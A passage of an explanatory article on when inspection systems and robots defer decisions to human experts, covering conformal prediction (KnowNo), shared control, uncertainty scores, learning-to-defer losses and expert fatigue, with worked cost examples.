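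The cause of a change can also be unclear. Suppose the station in the running example starts rejecting 572 parts a day instead of 386. The number of defective parts may have doubled to 400, or the station may be wrongly rejecting 3.9% of good parts instead of 2%. An operator can find out which by re-inspecting the rejected parts, but this requires labeling them.

Engineers can't detect a change in specification from the images or the scores, so they have to learn about it from the people who write the specification.

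The expert's decisions on deferred parts provide labels every day, but those parts are not typical of production. If drift doubled the errors among the 9,500 parts that the station decides alone, from 59 to 118, the labels from deferred parts might not change. To detect the increase, the plant needs labels for some of those 9,500 parts, for example from random audits.

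## Robots that stop and ask for help

A robot on an inspection line can hand parts it can't classify reliably to a person. *A Task Allocation Approach for Human-Robot Collaboration in Product Defects Inspection Scenarios* (Karami, Darvish and Mastrogiovanni, 2020) describes a cell in which a mobile robot brings wooden cylinders to an operator, who puts them in front of a two-armed robot called Baxter. Baxter turns each cylinder in front of its camera and places it in a box for faulty or non-faulty parts. In the design, an expert double-checks a part whenever the accuracy of the robot's classification is below a set threshold.

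Instead of using visual inspection, the team labelled the cylinders with QR codes meaning "faulty", "non-faulty" or "cannot assess", so the experiment did not measure confidence. Baxter handed cylinders marked "cannot assess" back to the operator. The five runs showed that the robots and the operator could pass parts back and forth, but not that a robot would recognise a doubtful part. The operator also had to deal with problems unrelated to classification. The mobile robot sometimes failed to grasp a cylinder or dropped it, and the software sometimes missed the operator's arm signals.

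### When a prediction moves a robot

A robot's wrong action changes the situation in which it chooses its next action, whereas a wrong prediction at an inspection station affects one part. If a robot chooses correctly 95% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it completes a five-step task without a mistake 77% of the time and a ten-step task 60% of the time.

Stopping can also be risky. An inspection station can easily set a doubtful spring aside, but a robot may be holding a heavy object or blocking somebody's path when it stops. In the simulation by Gaus and colleagues, waiting caused far fewer collisions than driving on, but a raised robot arm gripping a valve can't simply switch off.

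The person also needs a question they can answer. An inspector can look at and feel a doubtful spring, but a household robot's owner can't tell what to do from an uncertainty score of 0.48. The owner can easily answer if the robot asks whether to take the plastic bowl or the metal one.

### Conformal prediction step by step

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system in which a large language model plans a robot's actions and conformal prediction determines when the robot asks for help. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to turn a model's scores into a set of possible answers, called a prediction set, that contains the right answer at a chosen rate.

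Suppose a person tells the robot to place the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter. KnowNo proceeds as follows:

1. The language model receives a text description of the objects, the instruction and a few examples from other situations. It writes four different candidate actions. KnowNo adds "an option not listed here" and shuffles the five options.
2. KnowNo prompts the model for the letter of the correct option and records the probability f(y) that the model gives to each letter y.
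3. Beforehand, the team has put N labelled cases through the same two steps. Each case i gets the score sᵢ = 1 − f(correct option), which is high when the model gave the correct option a low probability.
4. For a target error rate ε, the team sorts these scores and takes the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, counting from the smallest. The brackets mean rounding up. This score is called q.
5. The prediction set contains every option with f(y) ≥ 1 − q.
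6. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person.

With 400 calibration cases and an error target of 15%, the position is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to the 341st smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.85, so that an option needs a probability of at least 0.15 to enter the set:

| Option | "Place the bowl in the microwave" | "Place the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
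|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| The other three options together | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Prediction set | Plastic, metal | Plastic |
| Robot's response | Asks which bowl | Acts |

If a new case comes from the same source as the 400 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 341st smallest calibration score is therefore at least 341/401, or 85.04%. In that case, the correct option has a probability of at least 1 − q, so it is in the set. Using the 340th score instead would give only 84.8%, just short of the target.

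This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A poor model often gives the correct option a low probability, which raises q, lets more options into the set and makes the robot ask more often. When the team replaced its usual model, Google's PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, the new model was biased towards the letters D and E over A and B. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

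The team used single letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length. In simulated tasks with vague numbers such as "a few blocks", KnowNo asked for help 79% of the time, compared with 100% when the team calibrated on sentence probabilities.

For a task with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on whole tasks. The score of a labelled task uses the lowest probability that the model gave to the correct option at any step:

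f(task) = the smallest value of f(correct option at step t), over all steps t

The robot then applies one threshold at every step. It does not need to see later steps in advance, because the lowest probability in a task is above the threshold exactly when the probabilities at all steps are. At an 85% target, the set contains the correct option at every step in at least 85% of tasks. If the team had calibrated each step separately at 85%, a three-step task with independent errors would have succeeded only 61% of the time.

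### What the success rate covers

If the person always answers correctly, the robot fails only when the correct option is missing from its set, so the share of sets that contain the correct option is also the task success rate. The basic 85% is an average over all possible calibration sets, and an unlucky one could give a lower rate. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter cut, which gives them 99% confidence that the calibration set they collected will give a rate of at least 85%. For 400 calibration cases, their formula moves the cut from the 341st smallest score to the 357th.

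The guarantee holds on average over cases like those used for calibration, so a single task can be much riskier. The rate may also fall when the robot moves to another kitchen or its owner buys different objects. Labelling 400 cases took the team about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step ones, so a workplace could reasonably recalibrate if someone noticed the change.

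KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that people answer the robot's questions faithfully, and Ren and colleagues leave human error to later work. If the robot asks for help on 67% of tasks and the person answers 5% of the questions wrongly, success falls by up to about three percentage points. The robot must also identify the objects correctly and be able to carry out the plan, because calibration covers only the choice of action.

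A robot can have a high success rate over all tasks and still have a high selective risk. The method of Geifman and El-Yaniv limits selective risk, whereas KnowNo limits the failure rate over all tasks, including those in which a person helped. KnowNo also aims for small prediction sets, but smaller sets do not always mean fewer questions, because the robot asks for help whether a set has two options or four.

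### KnowNo's experiments

The team first tested KnowNo in a simulator, where a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls. Some instructions used unusual names for objects, some gave vague numbers and others left the direction open, as in "next to the green bowl". Each method completed 200 trials per type of instruction. KnowNo came closest overall to the target success rate of 85%. It asked for help in 18% of the tasks with unusual names and 69% of those with unclear directions.

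The main comparison was with a method called Simple Set, which adds options in order of probability until their total passes a target. This would work if the model's probabilities were accurate. For the tests with real robots, the team adjusted the target of Simple Set until it produced as many correct plans as KnowNo, then compared how often each needed help:

| Test | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | How often the robot asked |
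|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food by a person's taste (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Fetching and disposing of objects in an office kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | Never |

Ren and colleagues report a 10 to 24% reduction in human help compared with the alternatives. In the two hardware tests, help fell by 14 percentage points, from 72% to 58% of steps in one and from 81% to 67% of tasks in the other. The 24% reduction came from the simulator, at certain success rates and with the more ambiguous instructions. The person at the sorting table would have noticed less of a change, because the share of tasks with at least one question fell only from 100% to 92%.

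The robots asked so often partly because the team had designed the tasks to be ambiguous. In another test, with two arms and only ambiguous instructions, KnowNo needed help 92% of the time. Robots in a home or factory with clearer instructions would ask fewer questions, but the success rates without help show that this language model could not have managed these tasks alone.

In the kitchen, 87% of the robot's plans were correct, but it completed 76% of tasks, below the 85% target. The guarantee does not cover the 11-point gap between correct plans and completed tasks, because a correct plan still fails if the robot misses its grip. The correct option was missing from 13% of the sets, and the robot acted without asking in 33% of tasks. If it had acted alone every time the correct option was missing, the selective risk would have been high, with 39% of its unassisted choices wrong. In the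 best case, it would have asked for help every time the correct option was missing, and the person would have stopped it.

### Asking too much, too little or the wrong thing

Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, object that success and help rates do not show whether a robot asks at the right time. In their example, a robot asked to bring a soda offers a choice of Coke, Sprite and an apple. KnowNo's measure counts this as a success if the person wanted the Coke, even though the apple should not be an option.

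They define two error rates for the timing of questions:

- The overask rate is the share of unambiguous tasks in which the robot asks anyway.
- The overstep rate is the share of the robot's unassisted choices that are wrong. This is its selective risk.

Suppose a robot receives 100 clear instructions and 100 ambiguous ones, and asks about 20 of the clear ones and 80 of the ambiguous ones. Its help rate is 50% and its overask rate is 20%. If it asked about 80 clear instructions and 20 ambiguous ones instead, its help rate would be the same, but its overask rate would be 80%. To assess the content of the questions, Liang and colleagues measure how often the set of options the robot offers exactly matches the valid options, and how often it includes an option that is unsafe or contradicts the instruction.

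Their remedy is to make the language model reason about the ambiguity before it scores the options. They first build a store of 400 example tasks. For each one, the model receives the correct options and writes an explanation of why they are valid. When a new instruction arrives, the system adds the three most similar examples to the prompt. The model then writes an explanation for the new task and scores the options, and conformal prediction builds the set as in KnowNo.

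The explanation should give the correct options higher scores, which lowers q and keeps irrelevant options out. For example, a model whose explanation accounts for safety does not need to ask whether to put a metal or a plastic bowl in the microwave. Liang and colleagues report fewer unnecessary questions at the same statistical guarantee. The improvement requires more labelled data, with 400 stored examples in addition to 400 calibration cases. The model's explanations are not guaranteed to be correct, and if they are bad, calibration can preserve the success rate only by including more options in the set.

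### Turning a set into a question, and asking again

To ask for help, the robot has to turn its prediction set into a question. At the sorting table, the set might contain "put peanut butter in blue plate" and "put peanut butter in green plate". The blue plate is for food the person likes, so KnowNo can use simple rules to turn these options into "Do you like peanut butter or not?", which the person can answer without knowing what the plates mean. In the kitchen and two-arm tests, the language model wrote the question from the set.

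Sometimes several options are acceptable, as when a person asks for a soda and would take either a Coke or a Sprite. In multi-step tasks, KnowNo's guarantee then holds only if the person chooses the acceptable option that the model ranked highest, so the robot lists the options in ranked order and asks the person to pick the first acceptable one. If the correct action is not on the list, the person can supply it when the set includes "an option not listed here", and otherwise stops the robot.

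KnowNo treats the person's answer as final. The first chapter of *Hazy Oracles in Deep Learning* (Lemmer, 2023) calls this the oracle assumption. A model works from a single piece of information from a person and assumes it is perfect. Real input can be ambiguous, like a request for "the cup" when there are three. It can also be clear to another person but not to the model. Lemmer calls people who give such input hazy oracles.

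His alternative is deferred inference, in which the system asks the person for a second input when the first seems likely to lead to an error, and bases its prediction on both. The model still makes the decision, whereas with deferral in inspection the expert takes it over.

Suppose there are three bowls: a large plastic one, a large metal one and a small plastic one. The person first says "the large one" and then, when the robot asks again, "the plastic one". A simple way to combine the answers is to multiply the probabilities for each bowl and rescale them so that they add up to one:

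| Bowl | After "the large one" alone | After "the plastic one" alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large plastic | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Large metal | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Small plastic | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

It takes both answers to identify the bowl. A system that kept only the second would still have to guess between the two plastic bowls.

Lemmer found that replacing a person's input with a new one can make results worse. In one of his applications, a person draws a box around an object for a program to follow through a video. Nearly identical boxes could lead to very different results, so a second box was sometimes worse than the first. When the program always used the new box, error was lowest when it sent back about 15% of the boxes (a coverage of about 85%) and rose when it sent back more. A method that combines the inputs reduced error by up to 49% in tests on video tracking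 and on finding an object from a description. Lemmer estimated that choosing perfectly when to ask could remove over 76% of the error in two applications.

Multiplying probabilities this way assumes that each answer adds new information. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in a robot's own evidence. If a robot asks a model about one camera image using four different prompts and gets the same answer each time, its evidence still comes from only one image. The paper's method, PACT, groups outputs by source image, takes the lowest support in each group and adds these values together. If four prompts about one image each give 3 units of support to a handover, PACT counts 3 units, not 12. A second camera that also gives 3 units would raise the total to 6.

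PACT then checks the conditions for releasing the action. Depending on which condition fails first, the robot holds still, asks for confirmation or switches to a fallback. In an offline test, the team copied each output up to eight times, and none of the 720 responses changed for any of the models tested. This follows from the design, since adding copies of a value does not change the lowest value. The result does not show that the responses were safe. The method also depends on somebody correctly recording which outputs share an image.

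### Sharing control instead of asking

Asking a question works when the robot can pause and the person can answer in words, but guiding a gripper onto a valve isn't a choice from a list of options. In *SPIRIT* (Lee, Balachandran and colleagues, 2026), a system from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), a person controls the robot throughout, and how much the robot assists depends on its uncertainty. The robot is an arm mounted on a platform that hangs from a cable and steadies itself with propellers. The researchers want such robots to close valves and move inspection equipment in refineries, where people would be at risk.

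The operator steers the arm with a second arm that transmits forces to the hand. The robot compares its 3D sensor data with a digital model of the site, estimates where the valve is and pulls towards it. The two commands combine as

command = α · operator + (1 − α) · robot

where α is 1/2 as long as the robot's uncertainty about the position is below a threshold. Above the threshold, α becomes 1 and the robot's pull disappears. The team set the threshold at the upper limit of the uncertainty observed under normal working conditions. A headset displays the uncertainty and the current share of control, and the operator can change that share with a foot pedal.

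Fifteen people with little or no experience of remote control tried to grasp a valve that they could not see directly. When perception worked, all 15 succeeded with SPIRIT, in 62 seconds on average. With only a video stream and no help from the robot, 13 succeeded and the average time was 160 seconds. When the team simulated a perception failure, all 15 still succeeded with SPIRIT, but only six did with a version that kept pulling however uncertain it was.

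The size of that difference is strong evidence for switching off bad assistance, but weaker evidence of how often SPIRIT would detect a failure in a refinery. To protect the hardware, the team represented the failure in the comparison version as a pull that shook ten times a second. They disturbed SPIRIT's own perception with noise that exceeded normal sensor errors, so milder failures might not raise the uncertainty above the threshold. Fifteen successes out of 15 are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18%.

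SPIRIT has no statistical guarantee like KnowNo's. It also assumes that the operator can finish the task without the robot's help, which Lee and colleagues name as a limitation. But the operator already has a hand on the controls when perception fails, so nobody has to be called to an unfamiliar situation.

### Policies that don't list their options

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action policy, a single network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Such a policy doesn't produce lettered options for KnowNo to score. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, instead measure how far the robot's current observation lies from those in its training demonstrations. They use the internal features that the policy has already computed. With a single demonstration at distance d, their score simplifies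 to

u = 1 − exp(−d² / ℓ²) / (1 + λ)

where ℓ sets the scale of the distance and λ is a small constant such as 0.001. The score is almost 0 for an observation identical to the demonstration, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at twice that distance. It needs no second policy. Scoring 500 starting situations took the faster version 0.8 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 38.8 minutes for a method based on disagreement between two policies.

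The team tested the scores on ten simulated household tasks. The robot passed its most uncertain starting situations to a stronger policy, which stood in for a human helper. On a scale where 0 is random referral and 1 is perfect referral in hindsight, the two versions of the new score reached 0.50 and 0.51, and the two-policy method reached 0.48. But simply counting the demonstrations for each task reached 0.52. The scores mainly reflected which tasks the robot had practised. Within a single task, where the robot has to decide whether a particular attempt needs help, the best result was 0.11.

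Referral within a task worked better when the team altered the inputs, for instance by blacking out a camera or rewording the instruction. The best score was then 0.46, compared with 0.40 for the two-policy method. The stronger policy had trained on the same kinds of changes, which prepared it to help. With the wrist camera blacked out, it succeeded in 50% of attempts, while the robot's own policy succeeded in none. When something hid the target object, the stronger policy did 9 percentage points worse than the robot's own, and calling for help lowered performance.

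The robot also does not always fail in unfamiliar situations. Slight image noise raised the score for the wrist camera but did not reduce success. Some changes that the score detected almost perfectly lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others caused complete failure. A robot that asked for help in every unfamiliar situation would therefore sometimes ask unnecessarily.

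The same method can produce a separate score for each camera, the instruction and the position of the arm. A robot could use these scores to ask somebody to check the wrist camera or rephrase the instruction, which is more useful than a general call for help. But separate scores can miss a mismatch between inputs. If the instruction names objects from another task that are not in the scene, each input looks familiar by itself, and the mismatch shows up only in scores computed after the network has combined the inputs.

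Keller and colleagues propose such targeted requests but have not tested them with people. Their stronger policy also started each task from the beginning, but a person who answers a real robot's call may find the robot halfway through a task, with an object already in its gripper.

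## Taking the expert's own errors into account

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that the person who takes over a case always gets it right. But inspectors make mistakes, and *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (2023), which covers visual inspection in manufacturing, describes their judgements as subjective and inconsistent from one inspector to the next. Their errors affect how many parts a station should defer and which ones.

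Suppose the station has two groups of 250 doubtful parts and is right on 60% of each. Parts in the first group have a groove that the camera barely shows but a finger can feel, so the expert is right on 98% of them. Parts in the second group have a faint stain that the expert can judge only by appearance, as the station does, so the expert is also right on 60%. Reviewing the first group cuts the number of errors from 100 to 5, while reviewing the second takes just as much work and leaves the number at 100. An uncertainty score gives both groups the same priority because it doesn't take the expert's accuracy into account.

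### The threshold example with a fallible expert

In the earlier cost example, an escape cost 500, a false reject 10 and a review 2. The station called the expert for any part with a defect probability between 0.4% and 80%. Now suppose the expert misses 20% of defective parts and rejects 5% of good ones. For a part with defect probability q, the average cost of deferring is

2 + 0.20 · 500 · q + 0.05 · 10 · (1 − q) = 2.5 + 99.5q

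The first term pays for the expert's time, the second for the defects the expert lets through and the third for the good parts the expert scraps. Passing a part automatically costs 500q, which is cheaper than deferring when

500q < 2.5 + 99.5q, or q < 2.5 / 400.5 = 0.62%

Rejecting it automatically costs 10(1 − q), which is cheaper than deferring when

10(1 − q) < 2.5 + 99.5q, or q > 7.5 / 109.5 = 6.8%

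The station should therefore call this expert only for defect probabilities between about 0.6% and 6.8%.

| Defect probability | Cost of passing | Cost of rejecting | Cost of deferring | Best choice | Best choice with a perfect expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 9.99 | 2.60 | Pass | Pass |
| 1% | 5.00 | 9.90 | 3.50 | Defer | Defer |
| 10% | 50.00 | 9.00 | 12.45 | Reject | Defer |
| 50% | 250.00 | 5.00 | 52.25 | Reject | Defer |
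| 90% | 450.00 | 1.00 | 92.05 | Reject | Reject |

The station should scrap a part with a 50% defect probability without asking the expert, even though the prediction is as uncertain as it can be. Deferring such parts would cost an average of 50 per part, because the expert would let a defect through in one case out of ten, while scrapping them all costs an average of 5.

The upper limit depends mainly on how many defects the expert misses. If the expert still rejects 5% of good parts, the limits are:

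| Expert's miss rate | Call the expert between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% and 79% |
| 1% | 0.5% and 52% |
| 5% | 0.5% and 22% |
| 20% | 0.6% and 6.8% |
| 40% | 0.8% and 3.6% |

Above a miss rate of about 75%, no part is worth deferring.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) uses the same kind of formula but gives the expert a single error rate for both classes. An inspection line needs a separate rate for each, because a missed defect costs 50 times as much as a scrapped good part.

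### Reviews that release defective parts

The expert's errors also change the comparison between whole arrangements. Assume that the 500 most uncertain parts in the running example include 27 defective ones, of which the station alone would have passed 7 and rejected 20. With the fallible expert, the daily averages are:

| Arrangement | Escapes | False rejects | Cost per day | Cost with a perfect expert |
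|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station acts on every prediction | 10 | 196 | 6,960 | 6,960 |
| Expert re-inspects every rejection | 48 | 10 | 24,870 | 5,772 |
| Expert gets the 500 most uncertain parts | 8.4 | 80 | 5,997 | 3,060 |
| Expert inspects every part | 40 | 490 | 44,900 | 20,000 |

Re-inspecting every rejection is now far worse than having no expert, because the expert releases 38 of the 190 defective parts that the station correctly rejects. ZF also has an operator recheck every rejected spring, so the value of the recheck depends heavily on how often operators release defective springs.

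Deferring the uncertain parts still saves money, but much less than it would with a perfect expert. The expert catches most of the 7 defective parts that the station would have passed, but releases 4 of the 20 defective parts that it would have rejected. Singh and colleagues calculate a break-even price per review by dividing the savings from fewer automatic errors by the number of reviews. With a perfect expert, the 500 reviews break even at 9.80 each. Their formula omits the cost of the expert's own errors, and subtracting that cost from the savings lowers the break-even price to 3.93.

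All these figures assume that the expert's error rates do not vary with the model's score, which is unlikely to be exactly true. An expert would probably miss fewer than 20% of deep scratches, many of which the station confidently rejects, so the figure of 38 released parts may be too high. Faint scratches may be difficult for both the station and the expert. Rejecting a part with a 5% defect probability costs 9.50. Deferring it costs 7.48 if the expert misses 20% of the defects among such parts, but 12.48 if the expert misses 40%, so the higher miss rate makes rejecting the better choice.

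Engineers can test the assumption by giving the expert parts from across the range of scores, without showing the scores, and comparing the decisions with a more reliable check. They need many defective parts. If the expert misses 10 of 50 defective parts, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%. The upper limit for calling the expert would be 12.6% at the lower miss rate and 4.2% at the higher one.

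### Learning to defer

Engineers can also train a model to predict from the image whether the expert will be right. In learning to defer, they train this prediction together with the classifier, using records of the expert's own decisions. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the loss of the whole system as

L(h, r) = E[ℓ(X, Y, h(X)) · 1[r(X) = 0] + ℓ_exp(X, Y, M) · 1[r(X) = 1]]

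Here h is the classifier, Y the true class and M the expert's decision. The rule r equals 1 when the system defers and 0 when it decides by itself. The notation 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first term is the cost of the classifier's decision on the cases the system keeps, and the second is the cost of the expert's decision on the cases it defers. If the cost of the expert's decision is constant, Chow's rule solves the problem.

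If every error costs 1 and reviews are free, the lowest possible loss comes from the rule

defer x if P(M = Y | x) ≥ the largest P(Y = k | x) over all classes k

In words, the system defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. This rule maximises accuracy, which can be a poor goal for inspection. The expert in the cost example is right with probability 0.95 − 0.15q, so the rule would defer parts with defect probabilities between 5.9% and 83%. This range barely overlaps the one that minimised cost, 0.6% to 6.8%.

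### The softmax surrogate, term by term

Training can't minimise the number of errors directly. A tiny change to a network's weights usually leaves that number the same, so it doesn't indicate which way to adjust them. Researchers instead use a surrogate, a smoother loss that leads to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag add one output for "defer" to the network's K class outputs and apply softmax to all K + 1 of them, so that the resulting shares add up to one. For an image with true class y and expert decision m, their loss is

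−log p_y − 1[m = y] · log p_defer

The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier. It raises the share of the correct class, which lowers the share of "defer". The second term raises the share of "defer", but it applies only if the expert was right about this image. When both terms apply, they have opposite effects on the share of "defer", and the result depends on how often the expert is right about similar images.

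Let e be the probability that the expert is right about x. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training ends with

p_k = P(Y = k | x) / (1 + e) and p_defer = e / (1 + e)

Suppose a part has a 0.7 probability of being good and the expert is right about such parts 80% of the time. Dividing 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8 by their sum, 1.8, gives shares of 0.39 for "good", 0.17 for "defective" and 0.44 for "defer". The division preserves their order, so the system defers because 0.8 is the largest of the three probabilities. A surrogate that leads to the best possible decisions in this way is called consistent.

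Mozannar and Sontag also give a version for unequal costs. It weights the log of each option's share by how much cheaper that option is than the most expensive one. With the prices from the inspection example, the weights for two training parts would be:

| Training part | Weight on "pass" | Weight on "reject" | Weight on "defer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good part that the expert judges correctly | 10 | 0 | 8 |
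| Defective part that the expert misses | 2 | 502 | 0 |

The second part has a far larger influence on training, and nearly all of it favours automatic rejection.

Another approach is to train a classifier and a separate model of the expert, then compare their confidence. This leads to the same rule if both models are good enough, but the classifier does not adapt to the expert. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and a classifier that can draw only a straight line between classes. The expert is always right about the larger group. A classifier trained alone tries to fit both groups and fits neither, whereas joint training lets it concentrate on the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. On an inspection line, a small network could concentrate on stains if the expert finds every dent by touch.

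The loss has an optional weight, α, on its first term for images the expert got right. Setting α below 1 makes the classifier concentrate more on the expert's mistakes. However, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) note in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that the loss is consistent only when α is 1.

The evidence for learning to defer comes mostly from outside industry. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on small photographs, hate speech and chest X-rays, partly with simulated experts.

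### Why one-vs-all gives better probabilities

The softmax version can make good decisions while giving impossible probabilities. Rearranging the formula for p_defer gives e = p_defer / (1 − p_defer), where e is the estimated probability that the expert is right. A p_defer of 0.44 therefore corresponds to an expert who is right about 80% of the time. But the softmax allows p_defer to exceed one half. If training ends with p_defer at 0.6, e is 0.6 / 0.4, or 150%.

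Verma and Nalisnick found this in practice when they trained the system on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their simulated expert was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The estimate was above 100% for 39.4% of the test images, and its expected calibration error was 7.58% even after they capped it at 100%.

Their one-vs-all version keeps the same K + 1 outputs but trains each as a separate yes-or-no prediction. One output estimates whether the part is good, another whether it is scratched, and the last whether the expert is right. If g is the value of this last output, the probability that the expert is right is

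p_expert = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

The estimated probability that the expert is right, p_expert, is always between 0 and 1. It adds −log p_expert to the loss when the expert was right and −log(1 − p_expert) when the expert was wrong, so it is trained on both outcomes and doesn't have to share a fixed total with the class probabilities. The calibration error fell to 3.01% in the same test. The loss is also consistent, and accuracy was similar or better on tasks that included hate speech, galaxy images and skin lesions.

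A plant needs this probability to be accurate if it wants to compare the cost of the expert's likely errors with the cost of the station's. A drawback of the one-vs-all version is that the class probabilities no longer have to add up to one. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-vs-all classifiers may do worse when data are scarce or one class is much rarer than the others, and both conditions are normal in inspection.

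### The records that factories lack

Learning to defer requires the image, the correct answer and the expert's own decision for each training example. Factories often have only the first two. If a plant records the inspector's decision as the correct answer, the inspector appears never to make a mistake, and the system learns to defer everything.

ZF's labelling procedure has a similar effect, because it keeps only the image patches on which all the experts agree. In the remaining data, every expert's decision therefore matches the label. The discarded disagreements could have shown which marks inspectors find difficult.

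To collect suitable data, a plant would have to give a regular inspector a mix of passed, rejected and doubtful parts, record each decision, and then check the parts another way, such as with a laboratory measurement. In the running example, 2% of parts are defective, so 1,000 randomly chosen parts would include about 20 defective ones. An inspector who misses 20% of those would miss about four, which is too few to learn what missed defects have in common.

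Training a system to defer to several inspectors takes more expert decisions. In a master's thesis on fraud detection, *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson (2024) points out that many methods need every expert's decision on every case. A one-vs-all system avoids this because engineers can train each expert's output on just the cases that expert has judged.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a method that requires no joint training. Like KnowNo, the system acts on its own if its conformal prediction set contains exactly one answer. Otherwise, it picks an expert based on which classes each expert tends to confuse. The method needs only each expert's past answers paired with the correct ones, and these can come from different images than the calibration data. When an inspector leaves, the plant can add the replacement's record without retraining the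 network. But this record shows errors only by class, so it would not show that an inspector misses faint scratches more often than deep ones unless the plant recorded faint and deep scratches as separate classes.

### Learned deferral against uncertainty scores

If collecting the expert's decisions is so difficult, a plant may do better with an ordinary uncertainty score. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compares uncertainty scores with learned deferral for detecting glaucoma, a disease that damages nerve fibres, in photographs of the back of the eye. About 3% of the 101,442 images show the disease, so the imbalance is close to that of the running example.

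They tested two learned methods. The one-stage method trains the classifier and a "defer" output together. The two-stage method first trains an ensemble, then a small network that either chooses a class or defers. The five uncertainty methods were a single softmax output, an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, a Bayesian neural network and SWAG. SWAG fits a bell curve to the weights a network passes through during training and draws new networks from it. All seven methods used the same basic network design. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes, on the images that the system did not defer.

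If a method defers the right images, balanced accuracy should rise as it defers more. For the two learned methods, it rose at first, then began to fall at a review rate of about 15% for one and 40% for the other. Their review rates were also hard to control. Changing the rate required training a new model with a different cost setting, and small changes to that setting caused large changes in the rate.

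The two-stage method appeared to have learned a shortcut. It mostly deferred images of diseased eyes, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. On an inspection line, the same shortcut would send defective parts to the expert even when the station could have rejected them reliably. An expert who misses 20% of defects would then let some of those parts through.

Accuracy rose steadily for the softmax score, SWAG and the Bayesian network as they deferred more images, but fell at every step for Monte Carlo dropout. The uncertainty methods were overconfident, with most uncertainty scores close to zero. A small change in the threshold sometimes made a system defer every image. The Bayesian network's scores were so small that setting its threshold would have meant adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place.

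Wundram and Baumgartner then blurred the test images or added noise to them. Blur made little difference to most methods. With noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still behaved as expected, and the two-stage method consistently deferred images it would have classified correctly. On images from a camera absent from the training data, none of the seven methods classified well enough to make a test of deferral meaningful.

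The study is good evidence that a learned rule can be worse than a simple score at finding the model's own errors. It provides little evidence about whether learning to defer makes good use of an expert, because the comparison included no expert. Neither training loss includes a term for whether an expert was right, and the results cover only the images that the system kept. The learned methods therefore could not benefit from information about which cases a doctor finds easy.

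The test set contained only about 300 diseased eyes, which also limits the results. Once a method had deferred most of these, half of its balanced accuracy depended on the few that remained. The team notes that it tested only two learned methods on one data set.

### Experts who get tired

Even a correct record of an expert's errors can go out of date within a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy mammograms they cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. In the cost example, if an inspector's miss rate rises from 20% to 40% during a shift, the highest defect probability at which a part should go to that inspector falls from 6.8% to 3.6%.

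Mou and colleagues let the deferral rule vary with time. The system defers a case if the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right at that time. One version has a separate "defer" output for each time step. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier cases, including whether the expert's last verified answer was right.

They first tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts. Each one's accuracy over 50 steps followed that of a real person who had labelled such photographs:

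| Accuracy of the whole system | Person A | Person B | Person C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that ignores time | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate output for each step | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent network | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network without feedback on the expert | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

Most of the improvement came from learning when the expert usually gets worse. Withholding all feedback lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback mattered more when the expert deviated from their usual pattern, such as during a temporary slump.

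The team also replayed the 200 real answers from each person and found gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, the last too small to distinguish from zero. However, the team had already used these answers to build the accuracy curves it trained the system on. The test therefore shows that the method can handle people who find some images harder than others, but not that a person's pattern of accuracy would repeat on another day. A plant would need records from many shifts to show that.

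The other tests used chest X-rays and hate speech, again with simulated experts. On X-rays, the average AUROC rose from about 0.79 to 0.84 in one setting and from 0.77 to 0.81 in another. The team exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gains with a real radiologist could be smaller.

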